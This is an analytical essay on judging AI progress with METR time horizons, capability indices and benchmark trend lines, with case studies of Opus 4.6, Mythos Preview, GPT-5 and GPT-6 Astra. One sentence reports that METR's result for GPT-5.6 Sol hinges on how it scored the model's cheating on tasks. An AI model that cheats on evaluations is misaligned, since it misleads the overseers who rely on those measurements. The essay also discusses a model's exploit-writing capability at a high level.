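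The score of 1.04 only weakly supports the curve's shape. After one year, the faster curve is only 0.3 doublings above one with a constant 4.5-month doubling time, which is well within METR's measurement error. After two years the difference is 1.9 doublings, so a comparison in early 2027 would be a much better test. The team's newer model has a similar parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling becomes. According to METR's note, there is little data on this parameter, and changing it can shift the forecast arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

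### From the benchmark to the workplace

Naam tests whether benchmark horizons carry over to real work. In his comparison, index-based 80% horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. He finds that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons double every four months, work at OpenAI would be only 20 months behind the benchmarks, provided both improve at the same pace. Naam's other claim, that the gap is widening, therefore matters more for forecasts than the gap's current size.

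Google's published figures cover only one period, so they can't show growth. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. The lower half of this table comes from fitting a METR-style success curve to each month's two success rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| OpenAI research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
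| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, but the 80% horizon grows by less than a third in seven months. OpenAI's internal index gains 16.4 points a year, which implies 1.9 doublings in those seven months by the five-point rule. The gap between the index and the workplace horizon therefore widened by half a doubling at 50% success and by one and a half doublings at 80%. This supports Naam's claim mainly at 80%, where the estimates are much less certain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the table. The 80% estimate for OpenAI matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he adjusted his figure upward.

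#### Which tasks count

METR chooses self-contained tasks whose results a computer can check. OpenAI's figures cover whatever tasks its researchers chose to give their agents. Epoch AI illustrates the difference by comparing fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with coordinating five projects that span a million lines of code and have no clear test of success.

The success rate of OpenAI's agents varies greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for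 communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

A change in the mix of tasks can therefore look like progress. Suppose agents do only two kinds of task: monitoring, where they succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a fifth of their tasks to half, overall success rises from 36% to 52% without any change in the model. OpenAI warned that such shifts may explain part of its gain, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

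The direction of the error is unclear. OpenAI's September report found notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, and this shift would make progress look faster than it was. It also found researchers delegating longer and higher-level work, which would have the opposite effect. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by running its March and October models on the same sample of tasks.

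#### Whose hours, and whose successes

An hour on METR's chart is an hour of work for a skilled person who knows the field but not the particular project. Kwa and colleagues chose such people deliberately. OpenAI instead uses an estimate of how long a person would need. If that person is a researcher who already knows the code, a job that METR would list at five hours might take 30 minutes, and a model that completes it would be credited with only 30 minutes. This difference could explain much of Naam's gap, though even a factor of ten does not explain all of it.

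The two organisations also count successes differently. METR gives a model no help during a task, but in OpenAI's September data, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A direct comparison would therefore overstate how well OpenAI's agents work on their own. In the same report, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 47 fail and 13 are uncertain, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 53%.

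#### How much the gap matters

METR can reply that it never claimed to measure ordinary work. It says in its note that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI. Naam accepts that the charts may be right for the benchmarks they cover, and he calls some of the forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate". His criticism is strongest against people who treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI.

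In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues also tested judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the result. A forecast about automating research needs a trend on tasks like these, which one update can't provide.

The models are also more useful than an 80% horizon of 16 minutes suggests. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An unreliable model can still save time if its mistakes are quick to find. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and setting up the agent and checking its work takes half an hour. At a 46% success rate, delegating saves 53 minutes on average, even if the researcher has to start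 again after every failure. At 25%, the rate for serving code, it saves only 15 minutes, and one missed mistake could waste more time than that.

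## Judging whether one model is a breakthrough

An analyst can use the same trend line to forecast future models and to judge whether a new model is a breakthrough. To count as one, the model must score further above the line than the usual scatter would explain, and later models must keep the gain. Checking this takes six steps.

1. Choose the measure and the earlier models before looking at the new score, and fit the line to the earlier models only.
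2. Extend the line to the new model's release date and read off the predicted score.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. This gives the gap in doublings or index points, and dividing by the slope turns it into days or months.
4. Calculate the prediction interval and see whether the new score falls outside it.
5. Repeat the test on other measures, including one for the field in which the developer claims an advance.
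6. Look at the next few models to see whether they keep the gain.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. METR gives it a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. The five-model line from the worked example, which ends with Opus 4.5, predicts 7.1 hours for that date. The gap is 0.76 doublings, so at 151 days per doubling the model is 115 days ahead. The steeper line, fitted without GPT-4, predicts 9.0 hours, which reduces the lead to 49 days. Including Opus 4.6 in the five-model fit would have pulled the line towards it and reduced the gap to 0.52 doublings, which is why the first step leaves the new model out.

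The prediction interval for a new model released on day x is

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

where ŷ is the predicted logarithm, n is the number of earlier models and s is their typical distance from the line, here 0.35 doublings. The multiplier t is 3.18 for a 95% interval with five models. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the new model's own scatter and the other two terms for the uncertainty of the line, which grows with distance from the average date. The result is 1.34 doublings either way, or 2.8 to 17.8 hours, and Opus 4.6 is well inside.

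This is a weak test because METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so hardly any result on that date could have fallen above the interval. Five models are also too few to estimate the scatter well. With 15 models and the same scatter, the interval's upper end would be roughly 12.5 hours, only just above Opus 4.6's result.

METR's interval for the model, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers both predictions, and the size of the lead depends on which estimate we use. The estimate of 11 hours and 59 minutes came after METR's March 2026 correction, but the five earlier horizons came before it. The lead is 157 days if we use 14.5 hours, which appears to be the uncorrected figure. It falls to 17 days if we use METR's estimate adjusted for errors in task length, and to four days if we use only private tasks. Neither adjustment changes the horizons of most earlier models much, so the trend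 line would stay roughly where it is.

Other measures don't put Opus 4.6 clearly ahead of the trend. Todd finds it slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, but on it or slightly below at 80%. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, a newsletter analysis from May 2026, gives Opus 4.6's public ECI score as 155.2. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 would have reached 157 by the time Opus 4.6 was released. Opus 4.6 was a strong model, but the evidence doesn't show that it was a breakthrough.

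A later result also fits a steady trend, slightly faster than the five-model line, on which Opus 4.6 was an ordinary point. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, Astra is 48 days ahead of the line fitted without GPT-4, almost exactly the lead Opus 4.6 had seven months earlier. The comparison is only rough, because the figure is second-hand and comes from METR's newer tasks.

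### Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress

The research group AI Impacts applied a similar test to older technologies, partly to learn how likely abrupt progress in AI might be. As its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, the group converts the progress since the last data point into years at the previous rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

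Measured from the previous model, Opus 4.6 made 177 days of progress in the 73 days after Opus 4.5, a jump of 104 days. That is 11 days less than the jump measured from the fitted line, because Opus 4.5 was slightly above that line. Measuring from the previous model is quick, but any error in that model's score carries over in full to the result.

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals 100. Those thresholds suit technologies that improve slowly, such as bridges and ships. At 151 days per doubling, ten years of AI progress is 24 doublings, so a model would need a time horizon about 19 million times longer than the trend predicts to count as substantial. For AI, a better threshold is the top of the trend's prediction interval.

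Two of the group's other rules carry over well. It calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges the earlier trend clear enough to make the new point surprising. And it adopts a faster trend only after two jumps in a row.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten large and five smaller robust jumps across 37 technological trends. Another 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the trends were too unclear for this to be remarkable. About three-quarters of the apparent jumps were therefore not robust.

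The assumed curve matters as much as the data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but the sizes of earlier naval ships looked more like a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

These counts overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that people thought had jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a separate list of 50 technologies, 12 of them with big discontinuities, and guesses that four would prove large and robust on closer study. A reply suggests that even four may be too many. The estimate of four in 50 covers each technology's whole history, so the chance that any particular AI release is a jump should be much lower.

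### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Whether the model was a breakthrough depends heavily on the measure. The estimates below for the indices and single benchmarks come from Point Estimate, except for the cyber index, which comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The two leads on METR's horizons come from calculations explained after the table.

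| Measure | Lead over the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon (at least 16 hours) | At least 2.4 months |
| METR's 80% horizon (4 hours) | About 6 months, measured from Opus 4.6 |
| Public ECI (estimated at 160.4 to 161.5) | 1 to 2 months |
| AECI | 5 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 months (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 10 months |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | About 3 months |
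| Humanity's Last Exam, without web search | 1.2 months |
| OSWorld (computer use) | On trend |

#### The two horizons

Adding Opus 4.6 to the five-model line gives a prediction of 11.2 hours for 7 April, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 30 hours. METR's result of at least 16 hours is within that interval. The result may understate the capability of the model that partners received, because METR labels the version it measured "early".

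Two people had published forecasts of Mythos Preview's time horizon before METR released its result. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used general capability scores to predict about 16 hours. Todd used Anthropic's index and expected about 40 hours at 50% success and six hours at 80%. He said the six-hour figure was the one to watch, since it would mean six months of progress in two months. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon is four hours, which is 0.6 doublings short of that figure.

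Four hours is still a big gain over Opus 4.6's 70 minutes. It is 1.8 doublings in 61 days, which would take more than eight months at the six-model pace. But 70 minutes may be too low a starting point. METR found that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon would have almost doubled, to over two hours. Starting from two hours, the lead over the trend shrinks from about six months to less than three. Some of the apparent jump could therefore come from making fewer careless mistakes on easy tasks, which matters to users but is a different achievement from managing longer projects.

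#### Why the two versions of the index disagree

Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview, so Point Estimate estimated one in three ways. Running Epoch AI's code on the benchmarks Anthropic had reported gave 160.35, with a range from one month behind the trend to 3.7 months ahead. Swapping SWE-bench Verified for SWE-bench Pro and adding a few missing benchmarks gave 161.5. Converting Anthropic's AECI score to the public scale gave 161, a lead of 1.6 months.

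The third estimate helps explain the disagreement. It uses the same Anthropic data that put Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead on the AECI, but compares the model with the best from every developer instead of only Anthropic's earlier ones. By that comparison it was slightly ahead, whereas it was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models. Todd suggests another explanation for the gap, that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks. A reader of his post replied that the public estimate he cited was also converted from Anthropic's scores, so a difference in tasks can't be the main reason.

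Even the slight lead is uncertain, because Point Estimate dated other models by general release but had to date this one by its announcement. A lead of 1.6 months would disappear if general release came seven weeks after the announcement.

#### Ten months ahead on a broken benchmark

SWE-bench Verified shows the largest lead and is the least trustworthy measure in the table. OpenAI's audit found material faults in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved only the sound ones could score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones. Memorised solutions could explain that, although Anthropic says memorisation is not the main reason for the improvement.

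Converting a score gain into months adds to the problem, because a lead in months is close to meaningless on a saturated benchmark. The best scores on this one had barely moved for nearly a year, so the trend's slope was close to zero, and dividing even a small gain by it gives a lead of many months.

#### The cyber index

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index using a version of the ECI's method. On that index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A month earlier, Point Estimate had estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead and no better than GPT-5.5.

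Some of the early results came from a weaker internal checkpoint, a version saved during development, rather than the model that partners received in April. Scores on several of the first benchmarks were also close to the maximum. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known software faults, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. Point Estimate treated this as the best evidence against a large jump, but Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, in which case it could not show one. Newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym separate the two models clearly, as does Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack that the April version completed in three of ten attempts and no other model had completed.

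The lead applies to writing *exploits*, code that takes advantage of a known vulnerability. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. At 21 organisations, newly reported serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same funding. In the heavily audited code of curl, a program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

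#### Ahead in one field, on trend overall

A model can be far ahead in one field but near the trend overall because a general index averages over fields. If an index gave equal weight to ten fields, a model that was seven months ahead in one and on trend in the other nine would be 0.7 months ahead on the index. The ECI doesn't use equal weights, but it also dilutes a specialised gain.

Older technologies show the same thing on a larger scale. According to Grace, the first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was a huge jump for short messages, which had taken more than a week by ship. But it transmitted so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea.

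Searching many fields for a jump makes a false alarm more likely, as does searching many dates for a breakpoint. That is not much of a concern here, because Anthropic claimed a leap in cybersecurity at the announcement, before Epoch AI built its index. The 90% interval for the lead also starts at three months, so the lead is probably real even if the seven-month estimate is too high.

#### Was the reaction justified?

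In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus thought observers had overreacted to METR's chart. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, since the model solved nearly all the tasks. Marcus answered that 50% success is a low bar, that METR's tasks cover only software, and that the model was not far off the trend on the broader ECI. He also predicted that the model would complete fewer than 20% of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on online freelance work.

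He is right that running out of tasks is a limit of the test and doesn't prove a jump. His point about reliability is weaker than it looks. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one, as he says, but that describes its level rather than its improvement. Mythos Preview gained more over Opus 4.6 at 80% than at 50%, so a reader who cares about reliability has more reason to be impressed, though the doubt about easy tasks still applies. His ECI evidence, converted from Anthropic's scores, shows the model close to the industry's trend, but the model is still ahead of Anthropic's own trend.

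Marcus also suspects that much of the recent improvement comes from tools such as code interpreters. He may be right, but METR's earlier models had tools too, and a model's distance from the trend line is the same whatever caused the improvement.

#### Did later models keep the gain?

Todd listed four explanations for the jump: chance or catching up, an unusually large training run, general skills that make long tasks easier, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. He favoured the first two, partly because Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. Later models should drift back to the old trend if either of those explanations is right, but stay above it or pull further away under the other two.

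On the public index, scores drifted back to the trend. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5 reaches about 165 at the start of September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with a score of 164. But on Anthropic's own index, the unreleased models kept gaining, and METR found no faster growth in training compute that could explain it. Time horizons don't help, because METR's June result for GPT-5.6 Sol depends too heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating (METR, 2026).

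Mythos Preview was therefore a breakthrough in writing exploits and probably an early sign of faster progress at Anthropic. As a general model, it was one or two months ahead of the field.

### GPT-5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, disappointed many users and commentators, but METR's measurements put it on trend or slightly ahead. A trend line through GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on METR's older tasks predicts a time horizon of about two hours for that date. GPT-5's was two hours and 17 minutes, about a month ahead of the line.

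The disappointment makes more sense if people compared GPT-5 with the models they were already using. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures at the time as an hour and 32 minutes for o3 and an hour and 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous record. GPT-5 was only 25% above that record, and the 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes to 25. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier. A seven-month doubling time predicts an increase of about 45% over that period, and the actual increase from o3 to GPT-5 was 49%.

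GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times that of GPT-4, released 29 months earlier, but most of that gain had already come with o1, o3 and other models. When developers release models every few months, each one can only be a small improvement on the last unless it is far ahead of the trend. A new whole number in a model's name leads people to expect several years of progress at once.

Some readers had also expected a much steeper curve. One commenter under tdo's post called the 25 minutes strong evidence against the *AI 2027* scenario, whose widely shared graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 was far below that curve. A model can therefore disappoint people who expected faster growth and still match the existing trend.

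GPT-5 did even better on the newer tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. Its horizon rose to 214 minutes while GPT-4's fell, so the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 grew from 25-fold to 61-fold. A line fitted to the new horizons of the same three earlier models predicts 157 minutes for GPT-5, which puts it 71 days ahead of the trend. With only three models in the fit, the prediction interval is far too wide for this result to count as a breakthrough either.

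### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra appears to have made the most sudden advance of the four. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules a model has to work out for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, Astra scored 62.7%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, calling this "a meaningful step change".

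The general index shows no such jump. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an ECI score of 166. The frontier had risen 16 points in the 13 months since GPT-5, or about 15 points a year. That put Astra about one point above a trend line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5.

#### How steady growth produces a sudden gain

Both results can be right. Under the ECI's formula, score = σ(α(C − D)), the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise linearly with capability, C, at a rate set by the benchmark's slope, α. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.6 has log-odds of −5.29 and Astra has 0.52. Dividing the difference of 5.81 by the 10.8 ECI points between them gives a slope of 0.54 per point. With that slope, a model has an even chance of success at an ECI score of 165.

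| ECI score | Months since a score of 150, at 15 points a year | Predicted score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0.03% |
| 155 | 4 | 0.45% |
| 160 | 8 | 6% |
| 165 | 12 | 50% |
| 170 | 16 | 94% |

Capability grows by the same amount in every row, but the benchmark score barely rises in the first eight months and then rises by 44 percentage points in the next four. Someone who looked only at this benchmark would think something extraordinary had happened in the third period.

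A curve with two adjustable numbers can be made to fit any two scores, so testing it requires at least a third. The ARC Prize Foundation measured Claude Opus 5 at 30% on 24 July. If log-odds had risen at a constant rate between the release dates of Opus 4.6 and Astra, the best score on that day would have been 35%. The two figures are close, which suggests that progress on ARC-AGI-3 was fast but fairly even from February to September, with no unusual jump at Astra. The curve also predicts 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which has an ECI score of 162, and 37% for Claude Fable 5.1, so other results on the same setup could test it further.

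The required slope is very steep, about 13 times that of WinoGrande. Two possible explanations fit the formula equally well. The puzzles may all be about equally hard for AI, so models that can do some of them can soon do most. Or developers may have improved this skill faster than general capability, in which case Astra would be ahead in one field, as Mythos Preview was.

Grace describes the same effect in the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had gained speed and range for years, but none could compete with ships on that route until one could fly about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown made the flight in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the record passenger liner. The speed record for crossing the ocean jumped even though aeroplanes had improved gradually. Someone who had followed their range and speed could have predicted the jump, just as someone who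 knew the slope of ARC-AGI-3 could have expected its scores to rise sharply.

#### The effect of the harness

OpenAI's headline result on ARC-AGI-3 was Astra's score of 99.9% with the Provider Adapter *harness*, the software around the model. According to Live Science, rival developers can't use this harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, so 62.7% is the right figure for a trend.

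Changing the harness raises the score by 6.4 in log-odds, more than the entire gain from Opus 4.6 to Astra on the Standard harness. This comparison is rough because log-odds exaggerate small differences near 100%. Still, an analyst who plotted the 99.9% score with the Standard scores would mistake a software change for more than half a year of progress.

#### Which fields, and what kind of breakthrough

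Astra's lead also depends on the field. Lee reports that it scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Astra's overall score was also a record, but it was about where the trend since GPT-5 predicted.

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. The model's place on the trend line can't refute that, because a steady trend eventually crosses any given threshold, and the model that crosses it may be only slightly better than the last. Testing the claim requires checking directly whether a model has reached the threshold. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) describes one such test, in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six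 met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Astra's successor GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two models at the top of the index.

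## How the baseline and the chart change the account of a year

The choice of baseline matters even more for a year of progress than for a single model, because trend lines with different slopes diverge over the twelve months. Suppose the best time horizon is one hour at the start of a year and doubles every 88.6 days, METR's January 2026 figure for models released since 2024. After 365 days, it has doubled 4.1 times and reached 17.4 hours. The table compares that result with METR's three trend lines, all starting from one hour.

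| Baseline | Predicted horizon after a year | Gap in doublings | Lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days (models since 2024) | 17.4 hours | 0 | None |
| 130.8 days (models since 2023) | 6.9 hours | 1.3 | 5.7 months |
| 196.5 days (models since 2019) | 3.6 hours | 2.3 | 14.6 months |

By its own line, the year is exactly routine. By the line since 2019, it packed almost 27 months of progress into 12.

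A slow baseline enlarges the lead in two ways. It predicts a shorter horizon, which widens the gap, and it takes longer to cover each doubling in that gap. A gap of 2.3 doublings is nearly 15 months of progress at 196.5 days per doubling, but less than seven months at 88.6 days. Anyone who reports a lead in months should therefore say which trend line they used to calculate it.

Even the 196.5-day line is slightly faster than the old pace, because METR fitted it to every model since 2019, including those from the recent period of faster growth. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year, or one doubling every 230 days. Against that baseline, the same year's progress is 19 months ahead.

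All of these comparisons can be useful. A forecaster who trusted the latest fit should have expected 17 hours, so they have no reason to change their forecast after this year. A legislature that wrote its rules in 2023 would learn more from the older baseline, because it shows how far AI has moved from what the drafters could have expected. Calling a result "on trend" is therefore not very informative unless the speaker says which trend line they mean.

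### How refitting absorbs a surprise

Analysts usually refit the line as new models arrive, so an acceleration that surprised them one year becomes part of the next year's forecast. In this invented series, the horizon had been doubling twice a year before its growth sped up.

| Year | Growth in doublings | Lead over a line refitted to the previous year | Lead over the original line |
|---|---|---|---|
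| 1 | 3 | 1 doubling | 1 doubling |
| 2 | 4 | 1 doubling | 3 doublings |
| 3 | 5 | 1 doubling | 6 doublings |

Someone who compared each year with the refitted line would report the same modest surprise three times. By the end of the third year, though, the horizon is 64 times as long as the original line predicted. If growth then stays at five doublings a year, year four matches the refitted line, while the lead over the original line grows to nine doublings.

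Refitting is still right for forecasting, because forecasts from the original line would become less accurate every year. But an account of how much has changed needs a fixed baseline. A report can easily include both the original and refitted lines, with the date of each fit.

### What "on trend" leaves out

A steady trend line can hide a change in what is driving progress. Reasoning models used a new method when o1 arrived in 2024, and METR's line for the period since 2024 is now fitted mostly to such models. The next reasoning model may look routine just because the line is based on models that already use the method.

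The faster slope METR fitted to Anthropic's models since October 2025 is a more recent example. METR thinks AI now accounts for most of the acceleration but that other causes played a large part at first. If so, the mix of causes changed while the slope stayed the same, and nobody could have learned that from the scores.

The trend also doesn't show when a routine gain crosses a practical threshold. Suppose giving an eight-hour job to an agent still takes three hours of a person's time for setup and checking. Delegating saves time only if the agent succeeds on more than 37.5% of such jobs. With a success-curve slope of 0.6 per doubling, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 35%, so delegating wastes about ten minutes per job on average. One doubling later, the model succeeds on half of them and delegating saves an hour. This doubling gives an employer a reason to change how people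 work, though it looks like any other on the chart.

### False calm and false alarm

Calling an advance "on trend" can falsely reassure readers because it sounds as if little has changed. If the horizon doubles every 88.6 days, it grows 17-fold in a year that is exactly on trend. The phrase means that the advance matched the forecast, and a forecaster can correctly predict something dangerous. thezvi makes this distinction about METR's findings at Anthropic, calling them unsurprising and the situation "rather grim".

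People who are alarmed by a trend can be just as careless. Marcus complains that people who saw METR's chart in May 2026 assumed the doubling would continue without slowing, which he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". Babies double their weight in about four months, and a 7.5-pound baby that kept doubling at that rate would weigh a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday. He expects AI to run into limits too, such as shortages of energy and chips, or problems where no formal check can verify the model's answer.

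The analogy with a baby's growth is a good objection to extending the line for decades, but a weaker one to forecasting the next two years. We know roughly how large babies grow, but nobody knows where AI's ceiling is. A horizon of one working month is less than four doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so growth could reach it and still stop long before the trend became absurd.

Alarmed readers can also miss evidence that should reassure them. According to Second Thoughts, when METR first published its chart in 2025, many people took it as confirmation that AI capable of replacing most workers would arrive within five years. The newsletter thought the study offered little evidence about such AI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

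Both mistakes come from using the same word for surprise and importance. It is safer to give the growth and the baselines together. For the year in the first table, a writer could say, "The horizon grew 17-fold, as the trend since 2024 predicted, and ended almost five times as long as the trend since 2019 predicted." Readers can then decide whether to worry without having to work out which trend the writer meant.

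### What the vertical axis does to the latest year

The choice of axis can make the same growth look sudden or steady. In the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), METR's 50% horizon rose from one hour to about 12 hours. On a linear chart ten centimetres tall, with Opus 4.6 at the top, that year takes up 9.2 centimetres and all earlier progress fits into the bottom 0.8 centimetres. On a logarithmic chart of the same height, the year takes up 4.7 centimetres if the chart starts with GPT-4 and 2.5 centimetres if it starts with GPT-2.

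A logarithmic axis can also make a real acceleration hard to see. Todd notes that the revenue of frontier AI companies looks "pretty linear" on a log chart, even though its doubling time fell from about seven months in 2024 to four in early 2026. The slope steepens by only about a third each year, which is easy to overlook in a short, noisy series. Printing the yearly growth factors beside the chart would prevent readers from missing the change.

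Exponential growth curves sharply upward on a linear axis, not on a log axis, but even people who follow the subject mix the two up. A reader commenting under Marcus's article wrote that the log scale makes linear progress look exponential, and that a linear axis would show steady, incremental gains instead of a "hockey stick".

### Experiments on reading growth

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) gave participants the early values of a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extrapolate it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. The underestimates were worse for faster-growing series. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience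 with growth processes improved the participants' answers.

An estimate that is too low by a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings behind, or almost ten months on the 88.6-day line. If readers of AI news make errors near that size, a result that a forecaster calls routine could astonish them. Part of the disagreement over whether a model is a breakthrough would then come from miscalculating the trend.

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents the same COVID-19 death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. About 84% of the linear group correctly compared the number of deaths in two different weeks, but only 41% of the logarithmic group did. People who saw the logarithmic chart also made less accurate predictions, and the two groups differed in how worried they were and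 which policies they preferred. Romano and colleagues recommended linear charts as the default for the general public.

Sevi and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion about attitudes. They ran a similar survey experiment in Canada with charts of COVID-19 cases, and whether the axis was logarithmic or linear made no detectable difference to support for confinement (*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*).

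The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. They used different countries, data and policy questions. People can also misread a chart without changing their minds about a lockdown, particularly if they already have firm opinions from the news and their own lives. The comprehension finding is stronger because the difference was large and the question had a correct answer.

None of these experiments used a chart of AI progress, so the results may not carry over. Few readers know what a 50% time horizon is, so they may rely more on the shape of the curve than they would with a chart of deaths. Researchers could easily test whether the results carry over by showing people METR's horizons on either a linear or a logarithmic axis, then asking which of two years added more hours and in which year the horizon doubled faster. The linear axis should help with the first question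 and the logarithmic axis with the second.

### METR's chart in the press

Much of the alarm in 2026 press accounts of METR's chart came from the experts. After METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the mood had gone "from feverish to panicked". The article quotes a METR researcher who had told old college friends to expect something "totally insane and chaotic". METR's Joel Becker said he had stopped paying into a pension. He also said his team was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements. The article explains clearly that at its 50% horizon a model fails as often as it succeeds.

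The baseline is the weak point of Coast FM's account. The article gives METR's doubling time as roughly seven months and presents the new result as a sign that progress was speeding up. But METR had already published faster doubling times in January, so much of the acceleration that the article reported as news was already in METR's latest fit. A trend line that starts at Claude Opus 4.5 and doubles every 196.5 days gives a horizon of 6.9 hours at the release date of Opus 4.6, and one that doubles every 88.6 days gives 9.4 hours. METR's corrected estimate of 12 hours is about five months ahead of the slower line but only one month ahead of the faster one.

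The same article later says that progress "could just as easily be slowing down". That isn't a fair description of the trend, which is based on many models and is known much more precisely than the result for any one of them. It would be reasonable if Opus 4.6 were the only evidence, because the low end of METR's interval for that model, 5.3 hours, is no higher than the estimate for its predecessor.

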